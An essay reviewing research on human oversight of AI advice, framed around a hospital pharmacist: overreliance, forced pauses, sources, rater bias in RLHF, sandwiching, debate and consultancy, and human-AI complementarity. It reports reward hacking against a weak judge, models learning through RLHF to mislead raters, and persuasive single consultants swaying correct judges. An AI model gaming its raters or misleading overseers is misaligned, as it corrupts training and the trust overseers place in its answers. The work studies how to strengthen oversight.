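Withholding answers may be more useful when the goal is to learn. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) asked 85 students and recent graduates to study a concept and solve a puzzle about weighing coins, each using one of four chatbots. People with an ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but scored 1.90 out of 3 for explaining it and 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle. People whose chatbot guided them with hints scored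 significantly higher on the puzzle, by more than one standard deviation, and didn't find the work harder.

The ratings and test scores use different scales, so they can't show exactly how overconfident people were. Eleftheriou and colleagues also measured what people learned, not which answers they accepted. Their results are a reason to try hints when training pharmacists. But on a busy ward, hints might lead the pharmacist to stop using good advice, as Bo and colleagues' participants did.

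### Forced pauses

Designers can also make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, make their own choice or wait 30 seconds.

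When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people chose the same one 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time if they had one of the three pauses. The pauses also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, still below the 49% among people with no AI. On a stricter measure that also considered the replacement they chose, people followed the AI's errors 30% of the time without a pause and 26% with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

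Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient 56% of the time without a pause and 57% with one. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, people's accuracy on that portion must have been roughly 72% without a pause and 67% with one. The pauses therefore prevented about as many right answers as they added.

If the AI were more accurate, say right 95% of the time, and people behaved the same way, the same pauses would lower their overall accuracy by about 4 points. It would make more sense to use pauses only for types of task where the capability profile shows frequent errors, or where errors do the most damage.

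Buçinca and colleagues also tested a line stating the AI's confidence, shown only when that confidence was low. People who saw this line did not do significantly better than those who got the explanation without it. The three kinds of pause did not differ significantly, so a designer could choose the least annoying one.

### Sources and contradictions

After their interviews, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 people on the effects of explanations and sources. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw answers from an AI called Theta, half of them wrong, with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The final column shows what people's accuracy would be if Theta were right 95% of the time and they behaved in the same way:

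| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy if the AI is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 75% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 71% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 77% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw only the answer agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. Adding explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what a designer wants.

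The best display again depends on the system's accuracy. Showing sources alone led people to accept the fewest wrong answers, but adding an explanation led them to accept more right ones. By these figures, the combination gives better overall accuracy when the system is right more than about 57% of the time. A hospital that considers wrong approvals much more harmful than wrong rejections might still prefer sources alone.

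Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source link, while 45 clicked on at least one every time they had the chance. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. The links may not explain the whole difference, because people who open them may also be more careful in other ways.

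Kim and colleagues used real, relevant links that mostly led to accurate information. This may be why their results look better than those of Ding and colleagues, who found that even random citations raised trust. But when the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, Kim and colleagues' links also raised people's average confidence in their final answers, from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, even though most of those answers were still wrong.

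Contradictions within an explanation can also expose an error. One wrong answer from Theta included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so something else about those questions could account for the difference.

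Kim and colleagues suggest using software to highlight contradictions for the reader. This could help, since seven in ten people accepted answers that contained one. But if developers use the same software to train models to avoid contradictions, the models' wrong answers may become more consistent, and overseers will lose a useful clue that an answer is wrong.

### A screen for one recommendation

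These results suggest a screen that treats the parts of a recommendation differently. Recalled facts appear with sources, inferences appear with their premises, and judgments appear with the strongest case against them. For the 88-year-old woman, it might look like this:

| Part | What the screen shows | What the pharmacist can check |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled fact | The guideline's blood pressure target, with a link that opens at the relevant sentence and a note on which patients the guideline covers | Whether the target is right and suits a frail patient |
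| Recalled fact | The tablet can cause dizziness on standing, with a link to the drug reference | Whether the reference supports this |
| Inference | Her blood pressure is above the target. Premises: her latest reading, with its date, and the target | Whether the reading is correct and recent |
| Inference | The tablet could make another fall more likely. Premises: she has fallen twice this month after feeling dizzy when she stood up, and the tablet can cause dizziness | Whether her chart confirms the falls and the dizziness |
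| Judgment | Add the tablet. Case against: she lives alone, and a broken hip would be worse for her than a slightly high reading | No reference settles this, so the pharmacist has to decide |

Beside each part, the screen shows how accurate this version of the model is at that type of task, such as 95% for recalling facts and 60% for recommendations that involve weighing risks. The screen shows the facts and inferences right away, because the pharmacist can check them directly. It shows the model's judgment only after the pharmacist has recorded a decision.

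The screen also has to reveal what the model leaves out. If the model never mentions the falls, a neat layout will make its incomplete argument look more thorough. Ordinary software could therefore copy a fixed list of items from the chart, such as recent falls, kidney function and whether the patient lives alone, and display them regardless of what the model writes. The pharmacist could then see if the model had left one out.

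There is some evidence for most parts of this screen:

- **Sources:** Kim and colleagues found that links reduced agreement with wrong answers to factual questions. Nobody in that experiment tested links that open at the exact sentence, though the maze results suggest that making a check quicker will make people more likely to do it.
- **Premises:** The closest test is the highlighted path through a maze. Written directions didn't help there, so the premises should probably sit next to the chart entries they come from.
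- **The case against:** Two-sided explanations did well in Palod and colleagues' small experiment, but only on exam problems with definite answers.
- **Accuracy figures:** Qazi and colleagues tested a benchmark figure only in combination with ratings from other models, and it was not a separate figure for each type of task.
- **Deciding first:** This was one of the pauses that Buçinca and colleagues tested. It reduced overreliance without improving overall performance.

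None of these studies tested the labels "fact", "inference" and "judgment", the fixed list from the chart, or the screen as a whole. The labels could easily backfire if the model both writes the recommendation and labels it. It may present "the guideline requires another tablet" as a recalled fact, and the pharmacist may then check only whether the guideline exists. A trial of the screen should include some mislabeled judgments to see how many pharmacists notice them.

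The screen also takes longer to read than a one-line recommendation. With forty charts to get through, a pharmacist may skip to the judgment and approve it. A hospital could make this less likely by using the full layout only for recommendations that involve weighing risks, and showing routine drug interaction warnings with just a source.

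## Overseeing answers that the overseer cannot check

After that screen, the pharmacist still has to make the judgment alone, because no reference gives the answer. Overseers will face this problem more often as AI systems take on work that few people could do. Scalable oversight is a set of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that the overseer can't check directly. Most of these methods use AI to help the overseer, for example by having a second model look for mistakes in the first model's answer.

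When overseers can't check an answer, they have to rely mostly on trust and may not discover that it was misplaced. Their mistakes can also spread, because developers use many overseers' ratings for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those the raters preferred. A pharmacist who approves the extra blood pressure tablet puts one patient at risk, but a rater who gives the same recommendation full marks because it cites the guideline well helps teach the model to recommend the tablet to every similar patient.

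### How a rater's mistake becomes a target

Imagine that a model writes 16 answers to a question, a rater scores them, and the developer trains the model on the answer with the highest score. The rater means to score the quality of the advice, but displayed knowledge also earns points:

rating = quality + displayed knowledge

In this invented example, quality and displayed knowledge vary by the same amount from answer to answer and are independent, so an answer full of facts is no more likely to contain good advice. A perfect rater, who scored only quality, would pick the best of the 16 answers. If quality follows a bell curve, that answer is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations better than the mean.

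The real rater's scores add two quantities together, so they vary √2 times as much as either one. The winning answer scores about 1.77 × √2, or 2.5, above average. Quality and displayed knowledge each account for half of that:

gain in quality = gain in displayed knowledge = 1.77 / √2 = 1.25

The rater gets about 71% of the improvement that a perfect rater would get. Selecting a winner also makes the rater overconfident. The rater's errors cancel out across all 16 answers, but the winner's score is too high by an average of 1.25, because an answer usually needs some luck with displayed knowledge to win. The rater therefore sees an improvement of 2.5 when the real improvement is 1.25.

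Choosing from more answers increases both the quality of the top-rated answer and how much the rater overrates it. The best-rated of 1,000 answers would be about 2.3 standard deviations better than average, and the rater would overrate it by the same amount. Averaging the scores of a hundred raters wouldn't reduce the overrating if they all rewarded displayed knowledge equally.

With people, this way of rating works better, because those who know more also tend to reason better. If quality and displayed knowledge have a correlation of r, the gain becomes:

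gain in quality = 1.77 × √((1 + r) / 2)

When the correlation between displayed knowledge and quality is 0.7, the gain is 1.63, which is close to perfect. When the correlation is −0.5, so that answers displaying more knowledge tend to be worse, the gain falls to 0.88.

Quality still rises in all of these cases, but it can fall in real training, because a model can learn to write answers unlike any it wrote at the start. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on math problems using only ratings from a weaker model. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The ratings kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell, and the weaker model became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

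A developer without an answer key would have seen only the rising ratings, so would not have known when to stop. The judge in this experiment was an AI model, so the result shows that the process can happen but not how quickly it would happen with human raters.

### What human raters reward

Some of the most direct evidence about human raters is now history, because it comes from models that are several years old. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. They asked online workers to mark factual errors in the outputs, using Wikipedia or Google to check, and then checked a sample themselves. These figures leave out cases in which the model refused to answer:

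| Style of the output | Outputs in which workers reported a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Workers reported the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages appear to rest on only about 50 or 60 outputs per style, so the authoritative outputs may not have contained more errors than the cautious ones. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for the small sample to explain. However, the researchers were not independent experts and may have looked harder for the errors they expected.

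Other workers scored the outputs for overall quality, and gave higher scores to more assertive ones (correlation of 0.68). Scores also rose with length until the text began to repeat itself. In the first part of the study, factual errors lowered the quality score much less than a refusal to answer did. Training a model on these scores would have rewarded assertiveness and length along with accuracy.

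*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) found that training a model on people's preferences can make raters more likely to approve its wrong answers.

More recent studies often give raters help or ask them narrower questions. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged answers one sentence at a time, and some had an AI assistant for checking facts. Judging each sentence separately makes it harder for one impressive sentence to raise the whole answer's score. But raters were told to count a recommendation as accurate if it was reasonable and widely held. Under that rule, a rater could mark every sentence about the 88-year-old woman as accurate, including the recommendation to add the tablet.

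### Sandwiching

To test a method of scalable oversight, researchers need tasks that overseers can't check but to which the researchers know the right answers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by developing sandwiching, an idea that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then supervise the model, and experts score the result.

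For prescribing advice, the test could go like this:

1. Hospital receptionists question, correct or retrain the model until they believe its advice is sound. They can't ask a pharmacist or read medical books.
2. Pharmacists then mark the advice, and compare it with what the model produces under their own supervision.
3. If the receptionists' version is worse, the researchers change the method of supervision and try again.

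The aim is to find a method that the receptionists could use correctly the first time, without any pharmacists. People would need such a method to supervise a system better than every expert.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version in which people could only chat with a model, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions on subjects from high school to professional level. The other had five minutes to answer questions about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

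| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who used the model did better than either the model or people alone. The results come from only eight people, because Bowman and colleagues excluded two who did better alone than the model did. This keeps the model's ability between that of ordinary people and experts, but it also removes the people the model was least likely to help.

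Access to the model improved people's calibration on the story questions, where they had been underconfident. Their average calibration error fell from 17 points to 7. On the exam questions, their confidence rose from 54% to 80% while their accuracy rose only from 57% to 75%, and their calibration error doubled from 6 points to 12. Bowman and colleagues also combined the four people's answers to each exam question. Of the combined answers with 99% confidence, only 81% were right.

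These participants also learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning, and overseers need this kind of specific trust. They could learn it because they saw the correct answer after each question. Such feedback leads people to rely on a system according to its record, but overseers don't get it when nobody can check the answers. Bowman and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest letting people practice on a different task.

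The more recent *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to people who ask a model to write software but can't read code. It judges the requirements document the model writes rather than the finished program, because a fault in the program might come from either a coding error or a misunderstanding of what the person wanted. Separating these causes is useful for the same reason as separating recall from reasoning in a capability profile.

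### How debate and consultancy work

Sandwiching tests a method of oversight, and debate is one of the methods that researchers most often test. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018. A typical debate has four steps:

1. Researchers give two copies of a model opposite answers to a question.
2. Each copy writes an argument for its answer without seeing the other's argument.
3. Each copy reads the other's argument and replies, usually for two more rounds.
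4. A judge reads the debate and chooses an answer.

In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer, and the judge can ask it questions. Researchers usually assign the model the wrong answer half the time. This makes consultancy a harsh version of ordinary chatbot use, in which a person hears from only one model and can't tell whether it is right.

Debate should help if exposing a false claim is easier than making it convincing. The pharmacist might not notice that a recommendation leaves out the woman's falls, but mentioning them would help a second model win the debate. Debate differs from the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested, where one model wrote both arguments and neither side could answer the other.

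### What happened to people's judgments

In the NeurIPS paper *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both methods with 507 human judges. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments. For one question, judges had to decide whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s (the correct answer) or funded research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, made the arguments.

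People chose an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after the arguments. After the arguments, one group answered a related question instead of the original one.

| What people saw | People | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
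| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 | 57 |

Debate produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy. With consultancy, accuracy fell slightly, yet confidence rose the most, so someone who used confidence to choose between the methods would have chosen the wrong one.

Debate's main advantage over consultancy was that it misled fewer of the people who started out right. After debate, 4 of 38 switched to the wrong answer (11%), compared with 18 of 41 after consultancy (44%). The two methods corrected similar shares of the people who started out wrong, 19 of 54 for debate (35%) and 16 of 39 for consultancy (41%).

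A consultant probably disagreed with about 40 of the 80 people, and 34 people changed their answers. So most of the people a consultant disagreed with must have given in, much like the students who talked with a single chatbot in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

This is good evidence that debate helped, but the benefit may be smaller than 16 points. The debate group happened to start well below the 50% that guessing would give, so it had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by only 9 points, which could be due to chance. People who began with a wrong belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed, chose the right answer only 44% of the time even after a debate.

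Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carries over to related questions. That result was not statistically significant (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests), so it is still unknown whether people learn anything from debate that they can use on another question. They point out that people did about equally well on the original and the related questions, but with groups this small the true difference could be around 15 points in either direction.

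Confidence after a debate was still somewhat useful for identifying correct answers. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed the debate, 61% of all answers were right. Of the 28% of answers given with a confidence of at least 85, 75% were right. An organization could act on those high-confidence answers and send the rest to a specialist, but a quarter of the answers it acted on would still be wrong.

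Weaker AI judges gained little from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. None of the three small open models improved, and one fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models already knew many of the answers, so debate could help them less than it could help people. Still, a developer can't assume that a method that helps human raters will also help a model that replaces them.

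### Juries

Carro and colleagues also grouped judges who had read the same debate into threes and combined their answers. A majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the best results of any method they tested on people. However, the weighted vote was right in only two more of the 72 groups than the majority vote.

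Voting strengthens whatever tendency the judges already have. If three judges make independent mistakes, their majority will be right 65% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 35% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. A jury therefore needs judges who do better than chance, and it works less well when they share a mistake. The weighted vote was right 86% of the time when most members of a group had started with the right general belief, and 44% of the time when most had started with the wrong one.

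People who joined a group discussion after a debate became more confident but not more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, while their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Collecting their answers separately would be cheaper and probably safer. Panels of AI judges did no better with seven members than with three. Discussion improved the answers of seven-member panels that mixed different models, but not those of panels of copies of one model.

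Three pharmacists voting on a hospital's difficult recommendations would all make the same mistake if they had all learned to treat the guideline target as the goal for every patient. Adding a specialist in the care of older people would probably help more than adding a fourth pharmacist with the same training.

### Hidden facts and visible ones

Debate has worked best when the debaters have information the judge lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave debaters a science fiction story and asked judges questions about it without showing them the text. Debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help.

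Khan and colleagues also tried the best-of-16 example in practice. They had a model write 16 versions of an argument and kept the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. AI judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. A likely reason is that much of the effect cancels out when both sides become more persuasive, and the side with the right answer can find more support in the story.

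Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, using AI judges. Debate did better on all of them. But compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. It made little or no difference on mathematics, logic and other tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

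Consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant has to defend wrong answers half the time, so this 2024 study also tested consultants that chose their own answers. Judges were about equally likely to agree with the consultant whether its choice was right or wrong. When a debater chose its answer and an opponent argued against it, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices, though slightly worse at accepting right ones. If judges' ratings were used to train the model, consultancy would therefore tend to reinforce whatever answers the model already gave.

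These results suggest that much of debate's benefit comes from bringing missing facts to the judge. Debate would help the pharmacist more if the woman's falls were recorded somewhere in a long chart than if the pharmacist already knew about them and had to decide how much they mattered.

Debate can still help when the judge sees everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model try to solve a programming or logic problem and a second model, the critic, agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. Its score gave equal weight to recognizing right solutions and recognizing wrong ones. Adding the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no clear difference in the other two.

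In the three combinations that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the criticism instead of checking it. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, one of those judges checked the solution in 67% to 82% of cases when it had no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a tester can measure both factors in advance by comparing how well the critic and the judge classify answers already marked right or wrong, and by seeing whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

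Most of the benefit in those three combinations came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues consider wrong approvals the most important errors to prevent in training, because they teach the model to repeat wrong answers, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. Someone rating answers for training may therefore need a stricter criterion than an overseer deciding whether to use a single answer.

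Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. A hospital that wanted to try this could therefore ask for one criticism of each recommendation, which would take much less time to read than a full debate.

A critic can also improve ratings during training, as Kenton and colleagues found in a 2026 experiment. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed accurate for longer. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% and did not fall as training continued. Without the critic, it peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic provided about 45% of the improvement that correct answers did. The benefit depended on keeping criticisms short and carefully balancing the roles of solver and critic. With a deliberately weakened judge, letting the solver reply to the criticism also helped.

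All of these problems had definite answers, unlike the decision about the woman's tablet. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate could break a difficult judgment into smaller claims that a judge can check, but they haven't tested this.

### Whether debate rewards judgment or knowledge

Debate could help an overseer who mistakes knowledge for judgment, because both sides can display knowledge. In the earlier example, displayed knowledge counted fully towards an answer's rating. In a debate, only the difference between the two sides should count:

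preference for one side = difference in quality + difference in displayed knowledge

Two copies of the same model know the same facts, so the last term will often be small. If it is close to zero, the judge's choice depends mainly on quality.

But some positions are easier to support with facts than others, even when both advocates are equally well informed. The advocate for giving the woman another tablet can cite a guideline, a target and several large trials, while the advocate for leaving her treatment alone can cite only two falls and some dizziness. Suppose that leaving it alone is better by one point, but the advocate for the tablet displays 1.5 points more knowledge. A pharmacist who gave displayed knowledge as much weight as the merits of each option would choose the tablet by half a point, even after a fair debate.

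Existing experiments can't show how common this is, because none of them varied how much each side knew independently of which side was right. In a tournament between different models, Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, which is encouraging. But the best predictor of a debater's persuasiveness was which model it used. More capable models know more and also argue better, so this result doesn't show how much each contributes to persuasiveness.

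A direct test would give one debater extra knowledge that shouldn't affect the decision. The tester would choose cases on which experienced pharmacists agree, and give the judge and both debaters every fact they need. One debater would also get a page of accurate facts about the drug that have no bearing on the case. The tester would choose at random whether this page went to the side with the better answer, and would hold both sides to the same length. The judges' accuracy could then follow one of these patterns:

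| What judges respond to | Accuracy when the better answer has the extra facts | Accuracy when the worse answer has them |
|---|---|---|
| Only the quality of the answer | 70% | 70% |
| Only displayed knowledge | 70% | 30% |
| Both | 75% | 55% |

In the last row, judges choose the better answer 75% of the time when it has the extra facts and 55% of the time when the other answer has them. On average, they choose the better answer 65% of the time, 15 points above chance. They choose the answer with the extra facts 60% of the time (the average of 75% and 45%), 10 points above chance. Displayed knowledge would therefore have about two-thirds as much influence as the quality of the answer. With about 85 independent judgments in each condition, a tester would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point difference between 75% and 55%.

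The tester should run the same experiment with consultancy, giving some consultants the extra page and others only the case. If the extra facts influenced judges less in debate than in consultancy, the opponent would be helping judges ignore irrelevant knowledge. If they influenced judges just as much, a second advocate would still be useful for finding missing facts, but the hospital would need another way to handle decisions about patients like the 88-year-old woman, such as referring them to a specialist.

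## Checking that human oversight improves the result

A hospital that trains its pharmacists, redesigns their screens and adds a second model as a critic may still not know whether the pharmacists' checks improve prescribing. It can find out by comparing the pharmacist alone, the model alone and the two together on the same cases. Many evaluations don't test the model alone, so even when they show that the model helps the pharmacist, they can't show that the pharmacist's checks improve on the model's results.

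### Comparing the person, the system and both together

The tester needs cases with known answers, such as those from the capability profile, and no pharmacist should see the same case twice. Suppose a test with equal numbers of two types of task gives these shares of right decisions:

| Task | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming drug interactions | 80% | 95% | 90% |
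| Recommendations that weigh risks | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| Average | 77.5% | 77.5% | 85% |

On average, the pharmacist and the model together do better than either alone. But on drug interactions, the pharmacist makes the model's results worse by rejecting correct warnings. The hospital could raise the average to 87.5% by accepting the model's interaction warnings and having the pharmacist check only recommendations that weigh risks. A test needs about 430 cases in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 90% and 95%, so fifty cases are too few for a comparison like this.

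*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and people with AI, drawn from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured each difference with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, with a plausible range of −0.39 to −0.07).

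People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people working alone classified 81% of bird pictures correctly, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55% for people, 73% for the AI and 69% for the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI, though they didn't test this.

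When people made decisions by choosing from a fixed set of options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.27). Combinations seemed to do better at creating content (g = 0.19), but that gain could be due to chance. The decision result is more relevant to oversight, because an overseer who accepts or rejects an output is making a decision, and a person had the final say in more than 95% of the combinations.

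Most of those AI systems were not generative. The same team's *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI and draws on 420 mostly newer papers, with much the same result. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, against 1,955 for the first, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work. This fits the idea of assigning checks by type of task, but it is a correlation.

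### Physicians and a model that did better alone

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps.

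The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92% and scored 16 points higher than the physicians who had only the usual references, though the plausible range for that gap is wide, at 2 to 30 points.

The physicians may have gained little from GPT-4 because they ignored good advice or because they prompted it poorly. They wrote their own prompts, while the researchers used one that they had refined over several attempts, so some physicians may never have seen the answers that scored 92%. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial didn't test any of the explanations for the physicians' small gain, so it can't distinguish underreliance from poor prompting.

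Goh and colleagues also warn against using their results to justify diagnosis without a physician. Clinicians had already chosen and summarized the facts in each case. A model that does well on such summaries might do much worse with the 88-year-old woman if the summary left out her falls.

A later trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), removed much of the prompting problem by giving 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions. The model produced its own diagnoses, compared them with the clinician's, and criticized both. Some clinicians saw the model's opinion before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards. The trial used the same cases and scoring scheme as the earlier one.

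| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with the usual references | 75% |
| Clinician first, then the model | 82% |
| Model first, then the clinician | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and neither group's score differed significantly from the model's own. This result is much better than the first trial's, but there is still no evidence that the clinicians made the model's answers more accurate. The 75% comes from the first answers of the clinicians who later saw the model's opinion, so part of their 7-point gain may have come from reconsidering their answers.

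The average also hides cases that got worse. Among clinicians who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the model's opinion and fell in 12. A hospital would want to know why those 12 scores fell and whether any of the changes could have hurt a patient.

The clinicians' diagnoses also influenced the model, even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them first, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. So if a hospital wants pharmacists to decide before they see the model's judgment, the software should generate that judgment before the pharmacist enters a decision and hide it until afterward. Otherwise the model may repeat the pharmacist's decision, and the pharmacist may mistake that for an independent second opinion.

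Models may help more with decisions that have no single right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage patients, and those who could use GPT-4 scored higher than those with only the usual references. These questions are closer to the decision about the woman's tablet, but the higher scores are not evidence that physicians improve the model's work.

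### When a suspicious overseer makes results worse

There are strong reasons to worry that overseers will rely on AI too little. When an AI is better than a person at a task, the person working with it tends to do worse than the AI alone. As systems improve, they will be better at more tasks, and an overseer who disagrees with them will be more likely to be wrong. Advice to "always be skeptical" can then do harm, which is easy to miss because nobody investigates a good recommendation that a pharmacist rejected.

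Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A pharmacist who checks them catches 30% of the errors (6) and rejects 5% of the correct recommendations (49). The check results in 937 correct decisions, while approving everything unread would have resulted in 980.

Whether the check is worth having depends on what each mistake costs:

value of the check = (errors stopped × harm of an error) − (good outputs rejected × harm of a rejection) − cost of checking

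Leaving aside the time spent checking, the check is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 8.2 times (49/6) as much harm as rejecting a good recommendation. That is plausible if an error could cause a broken hip and a wrong rejection delays a tablet by a day, but less plausible if a wrong rejection leaves a patient without a drug they need. At two minutes per recommendation, the checks also take the pharmacist about 33 hours, or five and a half hours for each error stopped.

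The same check becomes harder to justify as the model improves:

| Errors per 1,000 outputs | Errors stopped | Good outputs rejected | How many times worse an error must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 45 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 6 | 49 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 49.9 | 83 |

Instead of ending all checks, a hospital with a very accurate model could check only the kinds of recommendations where errors are common. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 recommendations depend on recall and include 4 errors, while the other 200 require weighing risks and include 16. Checking only those 200 would stop 4.8 errors on average and reject 9.2 good recommendations, so it would be worthwhile if an error were more than about twice as harmful as a wrong rejection. Checking the other 800 as well would stop only 1.2 more errors and reject 39.8 more good recommendations.

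The hospital could also send rejected recommendations to a specialist instead of discarding them. In the original example, the specialist would have 55 to review. If the specialist judged 90% of them correctly, the hospital would still stop 5.4 errors but lose only 4.9 good recommendations. The pharmacist's suspicion would then do less harm, because a rejection would lead to a second review instead of being final.

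These calculations treat all errors as equally harmful. The check is worth far more than its average suggests if the 6 errors that the pharmacist stops are the ones that could kill someone, and less if they are obvious slips that a nurse would have noticed anyway. A tester should record which errors the overseer catches as well as how many.

### Planting errors in live work

The share of errors an overseer catches is hard to measure at work, because nobody knows which outputs are wrong. A hospital can get around this by mixing recommendations it knows are wrong into its pharmacists' normal work and counting how many they reject. Software must withdraw each planted recommendation as soon as the pharmacist decides, so that it can't reach a patient.

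Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. Software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags, records whether the screener notices, and then reveals that the weapon was not real. A screener might work for months without seeing a real threat, so without these images a supervisor would have almost nothing to measure.

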